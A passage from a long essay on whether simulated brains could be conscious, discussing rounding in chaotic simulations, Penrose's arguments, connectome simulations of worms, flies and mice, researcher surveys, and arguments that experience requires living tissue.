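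Storing a simulation's random numbers lets scientists repeat the same run, but it doesn't make that run follow the course the brain takes. Nolte and colleagues describe their restarted runs as "equally valid", and the same would be true of a simulation and the brain it copied. If scientists copied your brain at noon, you might feel a twinge in your tooth at 12:05 while the simulation was thinking about lunch. To follow your brain, the simulation would need a list of which of your synapses had released their chemicals, and nobody could make that list in advance if the releases were truly random. If you had died at noon, there might be no fact about what you would have felt at 12:05.

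This matters if we want to know what a particular person would have experienced, but it matters less for the replay argument, which requires only that one run come with some experience and that a second run repeat the first.

### When rounding ruins a simulation

Computers also store only a limited number of digits for each number. In a chaotic system, this can change the simulation's overall behavior as well as make its predictions inaccurate. An example is the doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 1.4 and then 0.4. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left. The next table compares the exact sequence with the one a computer produces when it keeps four binary digits.

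| Step | Exact value | Computer's value | In binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.6875 | 0.1011 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.0110 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.1100 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1000 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0000 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0000 |

The exact sequence repeats 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 forever, but the computer's sequence reaches 0 and stays there. The computer does every doubling perfectly. Its only error is in the starting number, and that error doubles at each step, from 0.0125 to 0.2.

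Storing more digits only delays the collapse to 0. In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) tried every starting number between 0 and 1 that a standard 32-bit format can store, more than a billion of them. All had reached 0 after being doubled 149 times, with any whole-number part dropped each time. An exact sequence typically spreads evenly over the range, so the computed averages are wrong as well as the individual values. Simulations of other chaotic systems failed less completely, but their averages could also get worse the longer they ran.

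The science writer Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, uses work of this kind by Coveney and others to question whether a digital computer could reproduce a mind. He is right that a simulation of a chaotic system can behave quite unlike the original. But the doubling map is an extreme case, because each step uses up a digit and nothing replaces it. If the computer tossed a coin for the last digit at every step, even the four-digit version would visit all sixteen values equally often in the long run. Noise in a simulated brain would keep supplying new digits in a similar way. That doesn't guarantee that the simulation's averages would be right, but it makes this failure unlikely.

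A computer with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, but this is unlikely to matter when simulating an experience as short as a toothache. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) reports that, for one simple chaotic map, the longest cycle grows with the square root of the number of available values. If something similar holds for brains, a simulation of just a thousand neurons, with one 32-bit number for each, could run for about 10^4,800 steps before repeating.

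Rounding errors may only send the simulation down a different course that the brain might equally have taken. The simulation then fails to predict what the brain will do, but a functionalist has no reason to think that its experience ends. If the errors gradually silence the simulated neurons, or make them all fire together as in a seizure, the simulation no longer works like the brain, and almost everyone would expect its experience to change. Scientists could detect this failure in the neurons' firing. To reach a stronger conclusion, Highfield would have to argue that experience depends on differences too small for any computer to store. Chalmers's reply about noisy brains counts against that.

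### Penrose's claim

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no program could do everything a human brain does, however precisely it calculated. He relied on Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement that the rules can't prove. He argued that mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so they can't merely be following those rules. Since this applies to any such set of rules, he concluded that their brains do something that no program does.

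Roger Penrose suggested that consciousness involves a kind of quantum event that depends on gravity, under laws that nobody has yet worked out. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these events happen in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

Unlike Searle, Penrose denied that a computer could simulate a human brain. If he is right, nobody could build the machine in the replay argument.

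Most logicians and philosophers reject the argument from Gödel's theorem. The unprovable statement is sure to be true only if the rules are consistent, and mathematicians, who make mistakes, can't tell whether the rules their own brains follow are consistent. The physics is doubtful too. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states Penrose's theory needs would last about 10^-13 seconds or less in a microtubule, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions and calculated longer times. But nobody has found a process in the brain that a computer couldn't approximate in principle. Quantum randomness wouldn't be enough for Penrose's theory, since a computer can use random numbers.

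### Worms, flies and mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues fitted a detailed model of 136 of these neurons to recordings of real neurons, then connected it to a simulated body, which zigzagged towards food as real worms do. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues point out in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) that the worm's connections alone don't predict very well how activity spreads, because its neurons also signal to one another outside their synapses.

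Shiu and colleagues simulated the brain of a fruit fly, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. They took the connections from electron microscope images and adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse. Switching on the neurons that taste sugar also activated the neuron that helps a fly extend its feeding tube. After they shuffled the connection strengths, that neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs.

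Researchers then tested the model on living flies. It predicted that 11 of 106 kinds of neuron would make a fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 of those 11 did, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106, while a guess that none would do so would have been right about 92. Across all the experiments, 91 percent of the model's 164 predictions were correct, or 84 percent excluding this experiment.

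The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, the direct electrical connections between them, chemicals that act over long distances, and internal states such as hunger. Its neurons also stay silent until someone stimulates them, so it can't show what happens when one neuron quiets another that is already active.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of this brain model controlling a virtual fly, and its chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes much more modest claims. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produced the walking. The engineers set by hand how strongly each brain signal affected the body, and most of the activity in the visual system had little effect on the fly's behavior. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, some neuroscientists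 accused the company of gross misrepresentation. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed standards of success.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated a fly's brain and nerve cord together, with 172,433 cells and 35.7 million synapses, without training any part of the network. In a virtual body, the simulated fly reached 95 percent of odour sources. When they rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached 18 percent.

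The wiring clearly mattered, but less than these figures suggest. Minnick and colleagues wrote the rule that compared the odour on the left and right and determined which way to turn. The simulated brain supplied only a number for how strongly the odour attracted or repelled the fly. In a simpler arena with three odour sources, setting that number by hand let even the rewired fly reach an average of 2.55 of them.

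They also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and 7 passed outright. The response to odours was the least realistic. Any odour activated 68 percent of the cells in a layer where 5 to 10 percent respond in a real fly, and the cells kept firing after the odour had gone.

Minnick and colleagues recorded the commands sent to the fly's legs, then replayed them with the fly turned 30 degrees at the start. The fly reached 2 percent of the sources, compared with 94 percent when its brain could respond to what it sensed. This shows that a recording works poorly when conditions change, but not whether replacing the responsive brain with a recording would affect an experience if nothing changed.

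Simulations of mammals are larger but harder to check. In 2025 Kuriyama and colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each neuron had many compartments, so the simulation could follow voltages along its branches. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows this cortex at rest, not controlling a mouse. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project, called it "a technical milestone" in GEN's *Brain simulation*, which seems right because it showed that a computer could run a model of this size, not that the model did what a particular mouse's brain would do.

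*CerebroSim* (2026) describes an even larger model, with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. That is about 560 synapses per neuron, whereas neurons in the human cortex typically have thousands. Nobody has a map of a human brain's connections to put into such a model.

Nobody could check any of these simulations pulse by pulse either, because no one has yet recorded every pulse from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They reserve the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal causes. By that standard, a simulated fly's convincing walk doesn't show that its brain has been emulated. Minnick and colleagues mention a project in which a worm's wiring, connected to a fly's body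 through a trained program, made the body walk like a fly.

### Why these results don't test for experience

All of these projects compare a simulation's firing or movements with an animal's, and Searle, Tononi and the functionalists could all accept a perfect match without changing their minds about whether the simulation is conscious. A bad match wouldn't settle much either, because a simulation that was a poor copy of a fly might still feel something. Flies are also a difficult case because we don't know whether real flies have experiences.

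Simulation results could count against Penrose's view that human brains do something no program can do. If he is right, simulations of human brains should keep failing somewhere, however much biology they include. Existing simulations are far too crude to test this. Simulations can also help show how much detail a simulation needs to behave like a brain, though experience might depend on something that behaviour doesn't.

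### What researchers think

Surveys of researchers have asked about machine consciousness, which is a related but different question from whether a simulated brain would be conscious. Francken and colleagues (2022) surveyed 166 people connected with the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. About two-thirds thought that machines, such as robots, definitely or probably could have consciousness, now or in the future. Someone who accepts integrated information theory could agree that machines could be conscious and still deny that a simulation on an ordinary computer would be.

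The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers in 2020, though not all answered every question. About 39 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, compared with 3 percent for AI systems at the time and about 35 percent for flies. Asked whether "mind uploading", in which a digital emulation replaces someone's brain, would be survival or death, about 27 percent favoured survival and 54 percent death. But some of those who answered "death" may think that the emulation would be conscious but would be somebody else.

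In 2025 Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists on the feasibility of brain emulation. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that someone could in theory create a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. The median dates for achieving whole brain emulation were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. These are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and a neuroscientist could expect emulation to succeed without expecting the result to be conscious.

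## Whether experience needs living tissue

A neuroscientist may expect a working emulation of a human brain to be built and still doubt that it would feel anything, because brains are alive and computers aren't. People who give this reason may think that experience needs the brain's electromagnetic field, cells that keep themselves alive, or a way of computing or using energy that ordinary computers can't copy. A machine could meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

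They also share a problem. Every creature that we know to be conscious contains water and DNA and evolved on Earth, and a functionalist can say that being alive is another shared trait that has nothing to do with experience. Comparing brains that are having experiences with brains that aren't would be better, but someone in dreamless sleep is as alive as someone with a toothache. These comparisons therefore tend to identify patterns of activity, not anything about living tissue.

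### The brain's electromagnetic field

Neurons produce electric and magnetic fields as charged atoms move through their membranes, and electrodes on the scalp can detect their combined effect. According to electromagnetic field theories, the physical basis of an experience is this field, not the neurons' firing that produces it. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth mentions the scientists Johnjoe McFadden and Nick Lane as having views of this kind.

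McFadden argues that an experience brings together the colour, shape and sound of a scene, although separate neurons respond to each. The brain's electromagnetic field combines contributions from all over the brain into one physical thing, so it seems a better candidate for the basis of a unified experience. But a functionalist can reply, as to integrated information theory, that the unity comes from how the brain combines information. The field's boundaries also don't match those of one person's experience. If two people lie with their heads touching, their fields overlap, but neither feels the other's pain.

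Lane argues that mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, produce surprisingly strong fields, which may affect when neurons fire. He also argues that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes behind these fields. If he is correct about anaesthetics, this is the right sort of evidence, because it comes from comparing conscious people with unconscious ones. But a drug that changed the fields would presumably change the firing too, and functionalists also expect experience to stop when the firing changes enough.

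A brain simulation calculates the strength of the brain's field without producing that field. The computer has its own field, but with a completely different pattern. Field theories hold that the brain's experience depends on the brain's field, so they imply that the simulation cannot have that experience.

But a field doesn't have to come from something alive. If engineers connected the simulation to an array of tiny transmitters that recreated the brain's field, the toothache should return. It should also return if the transmitters played a recording, unless the theory adds that the field has to affect neurons. A field theorist can therefore give a simpler answer to the replay argument than most functionalists can, but has to accept that a box of transmitters could be in pain.

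### Staying alive

Seth himself defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. (Searle gave his own view the same name.)

Seth's argument starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing the signals it receives and uses its errors to improve the guess. On this theory, what you see is your brain's best guess about what is in front of you. The brain also makes predictions about the body, but mainly to control it. When you stand up, for example, your blood pressure rises briefly to stop you fainting. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad because they come from predictions that help to keep the body going, whereas sights seem to be of objects in space because they come from predictions about what is there.

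He then connects prediction with the physics of staying alive. A living thing has to remain in the fairly few states in which it can survive, so its readings of its own condition have to stay predictable. The surprisal of a reading measures how unexpected it is. A reading with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits. Suppose an animal's temperature is normal in 9 readings out of 10. A normal reading then has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits and an abnormal one about 3.3 bits. The average surprisal, called the entropy of the readings, is about 0.47 bits. If the temperature is normal in 99 readings out of 100, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits.

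An animal can't measure entropy directly. According to the free energy principle, it instead reduces a quantity called variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprisal. Under certain assumptions, this amounts to reducing its prediction errors. Seth thinks even single cells do something like this as they rebuild their own parts and maintain their boundaries. He suggests that metabolism and perception both minimise free energy, and that this minimisation is in some physical sense the same process in both, though he says researchers still disagree about what the equivalence means.

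The free energy a cell gets from food and the free energy of a prediction are less closely related than their shared name suggests. The first is an amount of energy, while the second measures how well a model fits the evidence. Physics does link information to energy, since erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, but the same kind of limit applies to laptops. A robot could also predict its battery level and act to keep it up, so if feelings come from regulating the body, that alone doesn't restrict them to living things.

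Seth has more direct evidence that a neuron's signalling and its survival are hard to separate. In 2023 Chintaluri and Vogels found that neurons may fire some of their pulses to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, and those pulses would also send signals to neighbouring neurons. This is a good reason to include metabolism in a brain simulation, but it doesn't show that a simulation with metabolism would still lack something needed for experience.

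The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks metabolism matters for explaining the mind, though he notes in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that life has come to seem less useful for this purpose as it has become less mysterious. According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith argues that replacing living parts of a brain with non-living ones would inevitably change its inner workings and its behaviour, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and precise timing all affect neurons. Like Cao's objection, this weakens Chalmers's replacement argument but does not show that a silicon brain would feel nothing.

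Seth's thesis is that life is necessary for consciousness, but he claims only that this is plausible. He says he isn't trying to rule out conscious artefacts, and he expects them to become a more realistic prospect as machines become more like brains or living things. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he similarly describes consciousness as "more likely a property of life than of computation".

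He also considers a weaker claim, that we can understand human experience only by remembering that we are living creatures. He finds this easier to defend than the claim that experience depends on living material. But the weaker claim could be true even if a simulated brain had exactly our experiences, since the simulation would be a copy of something that evolved to stay alive.

Knowing that neurons are alive isn't enough to decide whether replaying their activity produces experience, either. In Gidon and colleagues' thought experiment, the woman's neurons keep themselves alive whether or not they affect one another, and whether or not she sees green. Seth would also need to say what the living cells have to do.

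### Simulating a metabolism

A functionalist can offer to include metabolism in the simulation. An atom-level simulation would already include every sugar molecule in the brain. Daniel Dennett has suggested that neurons may have to compete for food if a brain is to be intelligent. The forum post *questioning computationalism* initially gives a similar reply to this idea, that programmers can simulate the competition, as they have done for decades.

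A biological naturalist can answer that simulated metabolism doesn't sustain anything. A real neuron that runs out of fuel stops working and eventually dies. If a simulated neuron runs out of simulated fuel, the computer's memory still works and just stores different numbers.

This isn't quite right, because the simulated metabolism does sustain a real pattern in the computer, though not the hardware. Without the simulated fuel, the pattern of voltages that represents a healthy neuron would break down.

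Suppose engineers make the hardware depend on the simulated metabolism by fitting each section of memory with a switch that cuts its power if the simulated neuron stored there starves. No neuron starves during an ordinary toothache, so the switches never move, and the computer does just what it did before. If the switches make the computer feel a toothache, they do so without moving, like the idle copies of Klara attached to Maudlin's Olympia.

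The biological naturalist might reply that a switch doesn't amount to a metabolism, because cells do more than run the risk of dying. They pump ions back across their membranes after each pulse, and they constantly replace damaged parts. This is a better answer, because it points to something that happens during the toothache, not something that would have happened if the cell had starved. But we still need a reason to think that the pain depends on the pumping and repair, and not just on the signals they make possible. A brain without oxygen loses consciousness within seconds, but it also stops signalling normally, so both sides expect the loss of consciousness.

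Seth rightly objects that the reply that simulated rain would feel wet to simulated people assumes that simulated people feel things. But someone who thinks the question is settled because simulated metabolism sustains nothing is assuming that simulated people don't feel anything.

It is also unclear how well a brain must be able to sustain itself to have experiences. In *The key problem with the "brain in a vat" thought experiment*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2024) describes Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli's argument about what keeping a brain alive in a vat would take. The vat would have to deliver the right substances to the right places in response to the brain's own activity, and give it something to move and sense with. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the vat would be a substitute body, though not necessarily one of flesh and blood. One reader of Frank's article replied that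 a few seconds of consciousness wouldn't require all this. That seems right, at least for an experience like a toothache, because a brain that was about to die could still be in pain until it did. Experience therefore can't require the ability to survive for long.

### Energy and the way brains compute

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that people who think minds can run on any material have forgotten about energy. His argument, in outline, is:

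1. Real information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on particular materials.
3. So information processing depends on particular materials.
4. So it isn't independent of its substrate.

Thagard admits that this isn't strictly a proof, because A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. For instance, a lamp needs electricity, which may come from coal, but the lamp would shine just as well on wind power. He therefore claims only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases.

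Thagard's evidence is mostly about efficiency. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy, but that is only about 20 watts, whereas a supercomputer can need thousands. This helps explain why evolution produced brains like ours and why engineers are interested in neuromorphic chips. But one of his examples, an IBM chip with a million artificial neurons that runs on 70 milliwatts, shows that a machine can be efficient without being alive. And if simulating a brain took the output of a whole power station, that would be a good reason not to do it, but the energy use wouldn't make a simulated toothache hurt less.

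Thagard's conclusion about experience is a modest claim about likelihood. Poczobut, in *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* ("Is consciousness independent of its substrate?"), quotes him as accepting that some future simulations might be conscious, but finding it "equally plausible" that they won't be.

In a December 2025 paper, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argued that brains compute, but not the way computers do. They call this view biological computationalism and say the brain's way of computing has three features.

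The brain's computation mixes discrete events with continuous change. A neuron's voltage varies smoothly until it reaches a threshold and the neuron fires, and the pulse then alters the smooth changes in other neurons. Nobody can divide this computation cleanly into levels. Changing the brain's physical parts changes the computation too, whereas in a computer you can replace a chip and keep the program. The brain's limited energy supply also affects what it can represent, how it learns and which patterns of activity are stable.

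These are all plausible descriptions of brains. Milinkovic and Aru say only that if consciousness depends on this kind of computation, a conscious machine may need it too. They don't say that the machine would have to be biological.

A functionalist could accept the description but deny that all three features matter. Simulations of neurons already combine smooth changes in voltage with sudden pulses, though they calculate the smooth changes in small steps. The energy budget may explain how the brain came to be organised as it is without being part of what makes it conscious. If so, a simulation could copy that organisation without having the same energy limit.

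Seth discusses a related argument that starts from how computers work. Ordinary software is "immortal", in the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's sense, because it can outlast any machine that runs it. Keeping it immortal takes a lot of energy, since the machine must keep correcting errors so that every 1 remains a 1. Brains use so little energy that they probably can't correct errors this way, so whatever they compute is probably "mortal", or inseparable from the particular brain. Seth finds the argument provocative because it gives people who think the mind is computational a reason to doubt that it could run on a computer.

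A computer could still simulate a mortal computation and give much the same results, though Seth notes that it would use different computations to reach them. Whether that matters depends on how closely a functionalist thinks the simulation's computations must match the original's.

### Looking for the brain's software

The forum essay *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* is part of a series by Euan McLean. In an earlier post, McLean argued that brains have no software. He was disputing the "practical" claim that a simulation less detailed than the atomic level could have the brain's experience.

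For this to work, he says, some description of the brain must be simple enough to run and include everything that determines the experience. It must also be causally closed, meaning that the description at one moment is enough to predict the description at the next, without any finer details.

The three-cell machine has such a description, because anyone who knows the input and which cells are on can work out the next state without knowing anything about the wires. But if cell B sticks when it gets too warm, the simulation has to include B's temperature, and if that depends on a draught from the window, the draught as well.

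McLean thinks brains are like the machine with the sticky cell. Neurons' firing depends on the paths of chemical signals, the density of ion channels, temperature, blood flow and the surrounding cells. He counts four ways firing could depend on fluctuations in ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. A simulation could track ATP, but ATP's movement depends on further details, which would also need simulating.

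He also argues that we shouldn't expect evolution to have separated software from hardware. Computers keep them separate so that people can run the same program on different machines, but a brain only runs one mind. Keeping them separate also takes energy. And evolution adds new features by altering whatever is already there.

Seth describes an example of this from the 1990s, when Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure computer chips. Some of the chips worked only because of where their parts lay in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, so he tried evolving them in fridges. The example supports McLean's expectation about evolution, but it also shows that software and hardware can be inseparable in something that isn't alive.

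Several readers defended the view that neurons are what matter for conscious experience. One, who had worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, said that the information neurons carry seems enough to account for it, and that most of the brain's other complexity just keeps the neurons communicating. He added that if experience depended on every detail of the brain, we would lose consciousness whenever we entered a magnetic field or our body salts were slightly out of balance.

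Another reader imagined a building manager who tosses a coin to decide whether to set the heating to 20 or 20.1 degrees. The difference would eventually change what a tenant thinks about, but the tenant would still be the same person with the same kind of experience. Similarly, a video game is still the same game when it runs on two kinds of chip that round numbers differently, even though the same button presses will eventually lead to different results.

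McLean replied that he meant to argue only against reproducing the same conscious experience, and that he was leaving the weaker claim for later in the series. He also accepted that the case for each mechanism was weak by itself, but thought there were so many that at least one probably mattered. That conclusion depends heavily on how likely each mechanism is to matter. With 20 independent mechanisms, the chance that at least one matters is about 64 percent if each has a 5 percent chance, but about 18 percent if each has a 1 percent chance.

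The odds that these mechanisms matter also depend on what "matter" means. Some of them very likely affect which thought a person has next. Leaving one out of a simulation is much less likely to remove all experience, since people stay conscious through fevers, hangovers and lack of sleep, which must alter many of these mechanisms at once.

So McLean gives a good reason to doubt that a simulation of neurons alone would follow a particular brain thought for thought. His argument about software doesn't count against an atom-level simulation, which includes every mechanism he lists. He later argued against computational functionalism more generally, but claimed in his title only that it "probably" fails.

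### Block's meat machines

Block returned to the subject in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, which appeared online in 2025 and in print in 2026. He distinguishes a role from whatever realises it. Fragility is a role, because to be fragile is to break when hit. A wine glass and a biscuit can both be fragile, although different structures make them break. Similarly, a neuron and a chip might play the same computational role through different physical mechanisms.

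Computational functionalists think that only computational role matters for experience. Block argues that they have neglected the possibility that experience needs particular biological mechanisms below the level of the computation. He points out that a sophisticated AI system may be a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if roles matter most, but the animal may be the better candidate if mechanisms do, because its nerve cells work more like ours.

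Block argues that a biological mechanism may be necessary for experience, but he doesn't claim to have found it. The title of his forthcoming reply to Seth includes the word "speculative."

The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* credits Block with looking for a real mechanism but asks, much as the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau did, where it is. It also asks what problem such a mechanism would solve and how anyone would know they had found it. It suggests that processes below the level of one computation may themselves be computations, a difficulty Block acknowledges. If one molecule in a synapse affects another in a regular way, a more detailed simulation can include that effect.

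Block could reply that a more detailed simulation reproduces only another role, not the thing that fills it. But that is true at every level down to particles, and he doesn't think it matters what fills the role at every level. In his 1978 example, you would still feel pain if tiny spaceships took the place of your electrons and protons, because your synapses would work as before. He therefore needs to explain why it matters what makes a neuron work but not what makes an electron work. Otherwise a functionalist can say that a brain of chips would also feel pain, because its circuits would work as before.

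### Machines that aren't simulations

Many of these arguments leave room for some kind of conscious machine, even if they succeed against ordinary simulations.

| What experience might need | Could an ordinary simulation be conscious? | Could another kind of machine? |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's electromagnetic field | No | Yes, if it produced the right field |
| Being alive | No | Yes, but only if it was alive |
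| Brain-like computation | No, if it has to happen physically | Yes, if its hardware computed in that way |
| Brain-like use of energy | Perhaps not | Perhaps, if it used energy as brains do |
| Details below the level of neurons | Yes, if it included them | Yes, if it had them |
| A mechanism found only in neurons | No | Only if someone could build the mechanism |

Chandaria and colleagues treat substrate dependence as a limit on which materials can carry out a function, rather than as a separate level of organisation. They give living organisation its own level. This distinction is useful because it separates people who think silicon can't carry out some necessary function from people who think it could carry out all of them if someone built it into a self-maintaining creature.

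Seth's view is the most restrictive of those that set a definite requirement, but it doesn't rule out every artificial system. He doesn't think life has to be carbon-based, and he allows that a machine that was alive in the relevant sense might be conscious. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* lists Seth, Godfrey-Smith and Block among those who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all, but conscious artificial life is a separate possibility.

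Something can be both artificial and alive. Biologists have assembled frog cells into small moving creatures called xenobots, which don't occur in nature. If someone grew a whole human brain in a laboratory, along with a body, it would also be artificial, but these arguments would give us no reason to doubt that it felt pain.
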